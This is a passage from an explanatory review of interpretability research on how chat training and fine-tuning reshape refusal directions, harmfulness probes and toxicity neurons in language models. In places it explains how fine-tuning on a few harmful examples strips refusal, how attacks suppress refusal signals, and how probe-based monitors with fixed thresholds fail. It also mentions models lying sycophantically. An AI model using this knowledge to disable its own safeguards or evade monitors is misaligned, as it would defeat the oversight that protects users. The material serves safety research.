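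The 2025 researchers report limited forward transfer for refusal and say that neither Qwen's nor Gemma's base direction can successfully steer the chat model. This is fair for Gemma, whose base direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 7 percentage points, compared with 73 for the chat model's own direction. In Qwen the increases were 24 and 65 points, so the base direction had more than a third of the effect of the chat model's own. The results of removing a direction fit the researchers' summary for Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen removing the base direction worked almost as well as removing the chat model's own. On harmful prompts, adding either direction brought both chat models to 100 per cent refusal, but they had started at 85 and 98 per cent, which left little room for a difference to appear.

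Transfer therefore partly succeeded in Qwen, although it is listed as a failure in the summary. Qwen is also the smallest of the three models and the most likely to have had chat-style data in its pre-training. A base model trained on many conversations with an assistant may already be close to its chat version, which would make transfer easier in both directions.

The refusal counts in the two transfer studies may include some answers that weren't refusals, because both teams looked for stock phrases at the start of an answer, and a model can write such a phrase and then answer anyway. In one example from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, the researchers added a refusal vector to the chat model and asked about its favourite planet. The model began "As an AI assistant", said it had no personal preferences, and went on to talk about the Earth. A keyword count would record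 this as a refusal. Some of the 59 per cent counted as refusals in base Llama could be similar answers.

### Truthfulness as a control

Forward transfer could fail simply because chat training scrambles every direction. The 2025 researchers checked this with truthfulness, using the same Llama models.

The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements on simple subjects such as cities, inventors, animals and Spanish vocabulary. The base and chat models' directions had high cosine similarity. The researchers then used five sets of statements to build a probe from each model's direction, and tested it on a sixth. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the Instruct model's own. On statements about cities, for example, the base model's probe was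 correct 95.9 per cent of the time and the Instruct model's own 94.7 per cent.

To test causal effect, they showed the model four examples of statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new statement to label. Let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" over a set of false statements, and let P′ be the same quantity after adding the truthfulness direction. They measured the effect as

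(P′ − P) / (1 − P),

which is 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model becomes certain that every false statement is true. If P goes from −0.8 to 0.7, for instance, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83. A matching formula covers steering true statements towards "FALSE".

In the two fine-tuned Llama models, effects with a model's own direction ranged from 0.62 to 0.91. Replacing it with the base model's direction changed the effect by at most 0.04, and increased it more often than it decreased it. With either direction, the Instruct model labelled the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" false with near certainty. A pair of Mistral models gave similar results.

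So a direction can keep both its selectivity and its causal effect through chat training, and the method used here can detect that. Chat training doesn't disturb the activation space enough to make every transfer fail.

However, the truthfulness experiment is an imperfect control for the refusal experiment, because the two differ in prompt format and token position. For truthfulness, every model read the same plain statements, and the researchers took the direction at the same layer and at the last token of the statement. For refusal, base Llama read the request in a simple dialogue format, while the chat models read it in their official formats. The researchers took the refusal direction four tokens from the end in base Llama, two in the supervised model and one in the Instruct model. Activations at different tokens carry different information, so the vectors might differ even if training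 had changed nothing. But position can't fully explain the result, because transfer also mostly failed for Gemma, where the researchers used the last token in both models.

The output was also much more constrained, since the model had to choose between two words that the prompt had just shown it four times. Making a model change one word is an easier test than making it refuse an ordinary request in free text.

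Some aspects of truthfulness survive chat training less well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to match the user's stated belief. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen truthful answer above a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base models of both the Llama-3.3-70B family and Llama-3.1-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat models. Chat training left the representation of simple factual truth in place but moved that of sycophantic lying further from it.

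Ying and colleagues also found a direction that detects truth in every domain they tested. Steering with it made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering with domain-specific directions improved them. The Llama result is convincing because the researchers tested both detection and steering.

### What the asymmetry can show

Refusal directions from the chat models worked in base Gemma and Qwen, but those from the base models worked poorly in chat Gemma and only partly in chat Qwen. Each model's direction comes from its own activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the base and chat models behave differently on those prompts. The experiments therefore compare different directions, so they don't show that chat training changed what the refusal direction does.

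Suppose that u is the part of the activations that represents harmful content and v is the part that leads to refusal. A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, so its difference of means contains plenty of both. Base Llama refused only 21 per cent of the harmful prompts, so its difference should contain much less of v. For illustration, let

r_chat = u + v and r_base = u + 0.2v.

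Suppose also that both models refuse whenever the component along v exceeds 0.5, and that neither responds to u. Adding r_chat then makes both models refuse harmless prompts, while adding r_base makes neither refuse. Backward transfer succeeds and forward transfer fails, even though the two models respond identically to every vector. Training has only made harmful prompts activate v more strongly, which is a change in selectivity.

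The measurements rule out this simple version because base directions do work in base models. The same vector made base Llama refuse 59 per cent of harmless prompts, the supervised model 85 per cent and the Instruct model 8 per cent. This comparison is the best evidence in these experiments for a change in causal effect. It avoids the problem of different contrasts, since the vector and its strength stay the same and only the network changes.

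Even so, comparing refusal rates can be misleading when models start from different rates. Going from 1 to 59 per cent multiplies the odds of refusal by about 142. If every harmless prompt has the same chance of a refusal, the same multiplication takes a model from 0.06 per cent to 8 per cent. The Instruct model refused none of the 100 harmless prompts without steering, as expected at a rate of 0.06 per cent. The base direction might therefore multiply the odds of refusal equally in both models, with the Instruct model starting from a lower rate. As with backtracking, comparing the change in log-odds on identical text would show whether it does.

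The team that tested backward transfer also scaled each direction by an adjustable strength, while the team that tested forward transfer added each direction at its original length. If the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together than the chat model's, its direction is shorter, so adding it changes the activations less. Giving both directions the same length and trying several strengths would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in strength.

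The low cosine between base and chat refusal directions adds little evidence that training changed the direction's effect, because directions that are far apart can have much the same effect on refusal rates even within one model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-it, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests with missing information, and of requests that treat the model as a person. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet whichever direction they steered with, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose in nearly the same way. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, with one leading the model to cite a policy and another leading it to ask for clarification.

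The ordinary cosine is also a poor guide to selectivity. It counts every dimension of the space equally, though activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues compared it with a version that weights dimensions by their variation. For probe directions a and b, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, this is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well a truth probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Applying the weighted cosine to refusal directions would show whether the base and chat directions separate the same prompts, even when the vectors look different.

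Some vectors transfer well from base to chat models, so failure in that direction isn't a general feature of chat training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports the opposite asymmetry for vectors trained to improve reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, base vectors gave the instruction-tuned model 94 per cent of the gain it got from its own vectors, while vectors moved the other way gave only 38 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent from base Llama-3.1-8B to its Instruct version, the pair in which the refusal direction almost entirely failed to transfer. The later layers of the Instruct model still respond to many vectors much as the base model does. The reasoning vectors were trained for their effect on the output, so finding them didn't depend on how often a base model shows the behaviour.

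To show a divergence for refusal, researchers would have to measure one fixed vector's selectivity and causal effect in both checkpoints. The forward-transfer experiments measured the base direction's effect in the chat model, but not whether it still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones there. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer, although it studies a special training method that gives a model several refusal directions instead of one. The researchers saved directions from different stages of training and tested them in the final model. In each of three models, 7 or 8 directions were still significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but only 4 to 6 could bring the model's compliance with harmless requests below 80 per cent, and only 2 or 3 could bring it below 10 per cent.

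In these models, more of the old directions stayed selective than had a strong effect. But the researchers report both counts only for the final model. They don't report each direction's effect at the stage where they found it, so the weaker directions might have lost a strong effect during later training or never had one.

A better contrast would also help with the standard refusal direction. Base Llama refuses some harmful requests and answers others, so researchers could average its activations over each group and subtract one average from the other. Both groups are harmful, so much of u would cancel and leave more of v. If that vector also made the Instruct model refuse, it would suggest that the original transfer failed more because of how researchers extracted the base direction than because of what chat training did to refusal.

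## Recognising harm and declining to help as separate features

The standard refusal direction may mix recognising harm with starting a refusal, because the model refuses most of the harmful requests used to compute it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

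### Two positions in the prompt

A chat model's prompt template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to close it and start the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggests that refusal partly forms there. They therefore recorded activations at both the last token of the request and the last token of the template, just before the answer begins.

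The researchers formed one group from harmful requests the model refused and another from harmless requests it answered. At each token position, they checked which group the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful ones at the request's last token, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the template's last token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

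Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation, which is that the template's last token might also represent harmfulness, but wrongly for the requests that the model mishandles. To test this, they computed a harmfulness direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token, and steered with each. Both made chat models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not distinguish them. The cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but this doesn't establish that they are independent, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* showed that even perpendicular directions can affect each other when researchers intervene on them.

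The test that separates them puts the request inside a question. The prompt describes what the user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A negative word now goes with a harmless request. Zhao and colleagues gave these examples in a conference talk:

| Request | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
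|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (baking a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Dangerous | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

On the dangerous request, the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which now means harmless. This shows that the direction has an effect, which the result on the harmless request alone does not establish. A direction that represented harm would have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". The refusal direction seems to promote negative replies, whatever they mean in context.

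The test depends on telling the model which two words to answer with. When a reader of the forum post on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked what would happen without that instruction, the reply was that the steered model sometimes answers with something like "No" and sometimes ignores the question and declines to help.

### Fine-tuning that removes refusal but not recognition

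Zhao and colleagues then trained chat models further to accept harmful requests. This reversed the models' refusals but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. They also used the signal to detect harmful requests. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75 per cent of prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe requests.

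*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of change in six chat models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from 91–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent. The team had trained probes on the original models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models, these probes still ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one with a probability of 0.75 to 0.995. In 67 of 72 measurements, the probe did better than a classifier based only on which words the prompt contained.

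But with their original thresholds, the probes labelled at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts in the same direction. A monitor with a fixed threshold would have failed even though the scores still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues took their readings at the template's last token. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared both positions in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary data, such as general instructions and mathematics problems, which can also weaken refusal. In 84 of the fine-tuned models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, and one model answered 91.7 per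 cent of them.

They froze a probe from each original model and measured how far apart it placed the two kinds of request:

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores.

Dividing d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original gives the share of the separation that survives. The medians were:

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
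| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the request's last token, every model kept at least 97 per cent of the original separation. At the template's last token, less separation remained in models that had started to answer more harmful requests, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single model, the requests it went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast with difference-of-means directions. Where refusal weakened, Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction kept all its separation, while the standard refusal direction kept 43 per cent.

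Some of the stability at the request could come from vocabulary. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B by Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, found that a harmfulness direction from an almost untrained network already scored above 0.9 on the usual test. The score dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words. We expect fine-tuning to leave such word cues unchanged, even if it changes a concept of harm.

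Cao and colleagues found that, on matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, the models with weakened refusal kept 96 per cent of the separation at the request and 80 per cent at the template's last token. On requests from sources that the probes had never seen, the figures were 84 and 46 per cent. The separation therefore shrank at both positions, but less at the request.

These measurements concern selectivity. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position, and neither the surviving harmfulness signal nor the shrinking refusal signal has to be what controls the answer. Suppose, though, that they do control it, through a single connection like the one suggested for backtracking:

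r = g·c,

where c is the strength of the harmfulness signal at the request, r is the activation of the refusal direction before the answer, and fine-tuning lowers g. The harmfulness direction then keeps its selectivity and loses much of its effect on refusal. The refusal direction does the opposite: harmful requests no longer activate it strongly, but adding it still produces a refusal. One changed connection would cause two opposite divergences.

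Steering the original and fine-tuned models with both frozen directions would test this account. On their project page, Zhao and colleagues report that their fine-tuning changed the internal harmfulness and refusal signals little, but in their abstract they report this only for harmfulness. If the refusal signal did survive in models that had stopped refusing, the account would fail, because the change would have to come after that signal and the refusal direction would have lost its effect. In Cao and colleagues' results, at least part of the change comes before the refusal signal, but they trained on ordinary data, and training on harmful examples may work differently.

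### Feature drift

Chat training also changes which features are active. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and used 100 of them for each token. Reconstruction was only 7 to 8 per cent worse for chat models on chat text than for base models on ordinary text, and most of that difference came from the change of text.

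The base model's features could transfer this well simply because the two models have almost the same activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues gave both models the same text and picked out the tokens where the cosine between their activations was below 0.9, which was 13 to 17 per cent of tokens. The autoencoders still described the chat activations better than a copy of the base activations would have. But they did so with different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features and they share s, this ratio is

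s / (200 − s),

so the models shared between about 18 and 67 of the 100. These were the tokens on which the models differed most, and the overlap elsewhere is probably higher.

Galichin and colleagues use the term "feature drift" for a change in when and how strongly existing features activate. They tested whether it could explain refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base autoencoder's features by how much more active each one was on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. The top 64 features in the two rankings had only 5 in common.

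They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each list, as a weighted sum of the features' decoder vectors. Steering the chat model with the version built from the chat list made it refuse harmless prompts about half the time, compared with less than 5 per cent of the time for the version built from the base list. When they removed the chat version from the model, only about 10 per cent of its answers to harmful prompts were still safe, compared with about 70 per cent when they removed the base version.

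Part of this gap may come from the strength of the steering. The chat version had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, and the base version had 0.34. In a least-squares fit like this one, a vector with cosine k to its target has k times the target's length, so its component along the target is k² of the target's length. That is 26 per cent for the chat version and 12 per cent for the base version. If the team added the vectors at these lengths, the base version pushed less than half as far towards refusal, which might be too little to have any effect on a model that refuses only above some threshold. Repeating the experiment with the base version scaled up would show how much of the gap remains.

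The titles of *Feature Drift* and Ward and colleagues' paper on backtracking both describe fine-tuning as repurposing representations, but Ward and colleagues mean that a direction gains a new effect, while Galichin and colleagues, in *Feature Drift*, mean that features become active on new inputs. Galichin and colleagues ran all their interventions in the chat model, so they don't know what the drifted features would do in the base model. If adding those features made base Gemma refuse, then training would have changed what activates them without changing their effect.

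### Did the base model already have the refusal direction?

The 5-in-64 overlap seems to conflict with the earlier finding that harmful prompts already activate the chat model's refusal direction in base models. If the features behind refusal are mostly inactive in the base model, it is unclear why harmful prompts would activate the direction there.

The best-supported answer is that the refusal direction contains a harm component that both models share. If u (harm) and v (refusal) from the earlier example are perpendicular and equally long, and harmful prompts shift a base model's activations by u but a chat model's by u + v, the base model's shift along the refusal direction is half as large. The direction would then separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model even though the shift there has no refusal component. Galichin and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. The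 features from the base model reached a cosine of 0.34 with the refusal direction, while a fit to 64 random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach about √(64/2304), or 0.17.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found this division in 18 pairs of base and chat models. Their probes detected harmfulness about as well before chat training as after it. They measured refusal with the logit lens, comparing the scores of refusing and complying words before and after each component's update. In all 18 pairs, the MLPs (each layer's block of neurons) pushed more strongly towards refusing words after chat training, measured on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that probes on three base models scored 0.91 to 0.94 on harmfulness, not far below the 0.95 to 0.98 for their chat versions.

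*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* argues that alignment training also reorganises how a model encodes harmfulness, because harmful generation remains easier to separate from other abilities even with refusal disabled. The evidence comes from removing weights and observing what the model can still write, so it concerns producing harmful text, which may rely on different features from recognising a harmful request.

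The choice of measure could also explain some of the conflict. A projection adds up contributions from every active feature, including thousands of weak ones, whereas the overlap counts only the 64 strongest. Galichin and colleagues also took the two lists from different places in the prompt, reading the chat model at the template's last token and the base model at a line break after the bare instruction. Since refusal shows most clearly at the template's last token, some of the apparent drift may come from the template. The template is unlikely to explain all of it, because Weng and colleagues gave six pairs of models identical input and still found stronger refusal writing after chat training in each pair.

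The answer may also differ between models. The refusal experiment covers only one small model, and the autoencoders for Qwen2.5 worked almost as well on the chat version as on the base model, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in Qwen's pre-training data. A base model pre-trained on conversations might share many more than five features with its chat version.

Three experiments would largely settle what the two models share. The first repeats the ranking at the request's last token, with the same text for both models. If the lists match there but differ just before the answer, the shared part is recognition of harm. The second subtracts the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction and tests whether the remainder still responds to harmful prompts in the base model. The third steers the base model with the features from the chat list, ideally using a model old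 enough that its training data contained no chatbot text.

In the Olmo study, which followed a single training run, harmfulness directions from late in pre-training still classified prompts well in the finished chat model. But when Maruyama, Pace and colleagues steered that model with them, refusals changed only modestly, while directions from after chat training had a strong effect. This resembles the weak forward transfer in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). A shared harm component would produce this pattern, because it would be enough to detect harm but not to trigger refusal reliably.

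### Several refusal directions, and an attempt to tie them to harm

Refusal may consist of several features. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of their 11 refusal directions raised refusals in much the same way. When they removed the direction computed from harmful requests, however, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Sparse autoencoders showed a core of features common to all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to one kind. Fine-tuning that weakens refusal of harmful requests could therefore leave other refusals in place, and a steering test alone would not show which.

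The training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* creates such redundancy on purpose, so that suppressing one refusal direction is not enough to stop a model refusing. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, instead trained harmfulness and refusal to activate together. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found the two directions closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in late layers, so how separate the features look depends on where one reads them. Many successful attacks, they found, work by suppressing one or both signals before the answer starts. Their training therefore targets late layers. Let p_h be the cosine between the activation at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the cosine between the activation in the template and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

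max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r),

which disappears once both cosines reach a chosen margin m. For a harmless prompt, any positive cosine counts as a penalty. A matching penalty applies while the model writes its answer, because signs of harm often reappear there after an attack has hidden them in the prompt.

After training, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the targeted layers and later layers. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and neither model refused more harmless requests.

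Chua and colleagues describe this as coupling, so that activating either direction should trigger refusal. But the penalty has a separate term for each direction, and training can satisfy both terms by making harmful prompts activate each direction more strongly, without linking the two. The model is also trained to imitate ordinary examples of refusals. The drop in successful attacks could therefore come from a change in what activates the directions, with no change in their effects. If training had strengthened the harmfulness direction's effect on refusal, adding the same amount of that direction to the model's activations on a harmless prompt would produce more refusals after training than before.

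## Toxicity neurons that keep their effect but stop firing

Selectivity and causal effect are easier to tell apart in a single neuron than in a direction, because one set of weights determines when the neuron fires and another determines its effect when it does. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Lee and colleagues who measured refusal after harmful fine-tuning, used this separation in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* to study a model that had learned to write less toxic text. They found that training left the weights of neurons that promote toxic words almost unchanged but made those neurons fire less. This is the reverse of the backtracking case, where a direction seemed to gain an effect while responding to the same text.

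### Key and value vectors

Neuron i in a layer's MLP block has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, each with as many entries as the residual stream x. The neuron takes the dot product x·kᵢ, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function σ, and writes that multiple of vᵢ. Leaving out constant terms, the block's whole update to the stream is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ.

The key vector therefore sets when the neuron fires, and the value vector sets what it writes. Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. The model's σ is GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones, so a neuron that isn't firing still writes a little of its value vector, with the sign reversed.

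To find neurons connected with toxicity, the team trained a probe on 90 per cent of a set of 561,808 online comments, and it classified 94 per cent of the rest correctly. They picked the neurons whose value vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's direction. According to the logit lens, neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, and neuron 771 in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer made GPT-2's text less toxic, so the vector had a causal effect before training.

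### Less toxic text from nearly the same weights

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred over the other. It increases the ratio of the preferred continuation's probability to the other's, compared with the same ratio in a frozen copy of the original model.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation in each pair was GPT-2's normal output. To produce the other, they used the toxicity probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text. They tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers, and scored the answers with an automated toxicity detector. The average score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

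The same probe picked out the toxic neurons and guided the generation of the toxic examples, so the training targeted the direction these neurons write in. Training on toxic text written by people might affect other neurons more.

After training, all the weights, including the key and value vectors of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Yet the toxic neurons fired less while the trained model wrote its answers. Some of this drop could reflect the milder text it was writing. A comparison of the two models' residual streams at layer 19, paired by prompt, is less affected by this difference in text. It showed a consistent shift, and neuron 770 fired less after the shift.

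Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. Small weight changes in earlier layers move the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys before it reaches them. Most neurons don't fire on any given token, so their activations are slightly negative. Training moved many of the earlier value vectors in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying them by negative activations reverses their sign, so they push the residual stream along the offset. Each neuron contributes very little, but the contributions add up over tens of thousands of neurons.

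An example with invented numbers shows how this can stop a neuron from firing. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the second measures how strongly the model leans towards a swear word. A neuron in a late layer has k = (2, 0) and v = (0, 3). Before training, an insulting text produces x = (1, 0.5), so x·k = 2 and GeLU gives 1.95. The neuron adds 1.95 × 3, or about 5.9, to the second entry.

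Suppose also that 40,000 earlier neurons are inactive on this text, each with an activation of −0.05, and that training raises the first entry of each of their value vectors by 0.00075. Together they shift the first entry of x by

40,000 × (−0.05) × 0.00075 = −1.5.

The same text now produces x = (−0.5, 0.5), so x·k = −1 and GeLU gives −0.16. The neuron adds about −0.5 to the second entry instead of 5.9, although its k and v have not changed.

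### Two senses of selectivity

Training changed this neuron's selectivity if we treat the text as its input, but not if we treat the residual stream as its input. The neuron's activation on a residual stream x is σ(x·k), and k stayed the same, so the neuron would fire at 1.95 again if x returned to (1, 0.5). Its activation on a text t is σ(x(t)·k), where x(t) is the stream that the earlier layers compute from t. Training changed x(t), so it changed the activation as a function of t.

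So far, selectivity has meant how a projection varies across input texts. By this definition, the toxicity neurons show a divergence between selectivity and effect, as do the features that drift in chat models and the persona features that fire more after some fine-tuning. If selectivity is instead defined over the residual stream, nothing about the neurons changed and there is no divergence.

To monitor a model by watching which features are active, people need to know how those features respond to text. Judging whether the model could still write toxic text also requires knowing how they respond to the residual stream, because a different prompt or further training could move the stream back.

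Researchers can measure the two separately. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score that earlier work used to find safety neurons. For each neuron, it averages

|σ(k·x_aligned) − σ(k·x_base)|

over harmful instructions, where the two x's are the residual streams of the aligned model and the base model. With one key in both terms, any difference must come from the stream. The complementary test would keep the stream fixed and swap the keys.

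That test would be stricter than a cosine, because vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are still about 8 degrees apart. If the residual stream is nearly perpendicular to a key, turning the key by 8 degrees can change the sign of their dot product. Such a rotation is unlikely to be the explanation in GPT-2, because Lee and colleagues also report that the weights differed by less than 0.00001 on average.

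How far the response to text changed depends on whether the offset δ is the same for every text. If it is, the new dot product is

(x + δ)·k = x·k + δ·k,

and training has only raised the neuron's threshold. In the example, δ·k is −3. A more extreme insult with x = (2, 0.5) would go from a dot product of 4 to 1, so the neuron would still fire, at 0.84 instead of 4. It would rank texts in the same order as before but need a more toxic one to fire. The harmfulness probes that kept their ranking but lost their thresholds after fine-tuning behaved in much this way. Lee and colleagues themselves ask whether changing only the network's constant terms could reproduce what DPO did.

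Unchanged weights are only indirect evidence that the neurons kept their causal effect. An unchanged value vector still directly promotes the same words, but it also acts through later layers, which now receive a shifted residual stream. Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behaviour by intervening inside the trained model, so the model still had the means to produce it. Adding the same multiple of a value vector to the residual stream of both checkpoints, on the same text, would show how much of its effect survived.

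### How much the toxic neurons explain

Even when a neuron can produce a behaviour, its falling silent may not be why the behaviour stopped. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, tested this by silencing the toxic neurons directly in the original GPT-2. Setting the 100 most toxic neurons to zero lowered the toxicity score only from 0.453 to 0.403. Setting 1,000 to zero lowered it even less, to 0.436.

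This is because most toxic neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations. They already push the output slightly away from toxicity, and ablation removes that effect too. Ablating only neurons with positive activations lowered the score further, but ablating even 2,000 of them brought it only to 0.319 and made the model clearly worse at predicting text. "Stopped firing" therefore describes a minority of the toxic neurons, since most of the top 100 were weakly negative on average both before and after DPO.

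In a 2025 revision, Yang and colleagues extended the work to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small changes spread over all the MLP neurons. The team sorted neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points along the toxicity probe (toxic) or in the opposite direction (anti-toxic), and by whether the activation is positive or negative. Each group can reduce toxicity in a different way. The table shows the original GPT-2's score when the researchers set one group of neurons at a time to its average activations from the trained model.

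| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Falls | 0.335 |
| Toxic | Negative | Becomes more negative | 0.413 |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Moves towards zero | 0.410 |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Rises | 0.455 |

Lee and colleagues' explanation concerns the first group, which has the largest effect. Changing it alone achieves 48 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2. This is higher than the range of 2.5 to 24 per cent because the group includes every positively active neuron whose value vector points even slightly towards the probe, while the lower figures cover only a small set of neurons tied to recognisably toxic words.

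Any such percentage also depends on how one does the accounting. Separately, the four groups lower the score by a total of 0.20, but together they lower it by 0.34, so a group's share depends on which others have already changed. Yang and colleagues also computed how much less each neuron writes along the probe after DPO:

reduction = (m_before v_before − m_after v_after) · p,

where m is the neuron's activation and p is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Neurons that wrote less added up to a reduction of 48.0, of which the first group supplied 31.8 per cent. But other neurons wrote more, and the net reduction was only 7.2. The first group's contribution of about 15 is twice the net change.

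These opposing changes weaken one of the team's arguments. In the revised paper, giving the original model the trained activations of all four groups matched or beat DPO, or came close:

| Model | Original | After DPO | Four groups only | Neurons that write more toxicity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.536 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.686 |
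| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.611 |

(The original GPT-2 has a higher score here than in the first version of the paper, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.)

A neuron belongs to one of the four groups only if its change reduced toxicity. If the changes were random, about half of all neurons would change in that direction, and applying only those changes would also make the text less toxic. In the four models, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons wrote less along the probe after DPO. DPO therefore adds a slight imbalance toward changes that reduce toxicity, and sorting the neurons with those changes into groups doesn't explain where the imbalance comes from.

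The labels also depend on a single probe. When Yang and colleagues replaced it in GPT-2 with three directions, each for a different kind of toxic language, 74.7 per cent of value vectors pointed along at least one of these directions and against another.

Better evidence for their view comes from an experiment that used no activations from the trained models. They changed the activations of about 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, in whichever direction reduced writing along the probe. This lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia passages somewhat less closely. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Amplifying toxic value vectors made text more toxic, but suppressing them had little effect, which suggests that toxicity builds up from many neurons that push the output in the same direction.

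Much of what Lee and colleagues found still holds. The toxic neurons keep their weights, those that used to fire now fire less, and training works through a small shift spread over many neurons. But the shift can reduce toxicity without silencing a toxic neuron, because it also changes the output of all the other neurons. The drop in the toxic neurons' firing explains only part of the change in the model's behaviour.

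### Larger models

The final version of Lee and colleagues' paper adds Llama-2-7B, whose toxicity score fell from 0.359 to 0.138. As in GPT-2, the toxic value vectors hardly changed and the neurons became less active. But the team didn't find the pattern of shifts in earlier value vectors that produced the offset there.

Llama's neurons are gated. Each has two vectors that read the stream, k and w, and its activation is

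m = σ(x·k)(x·w).

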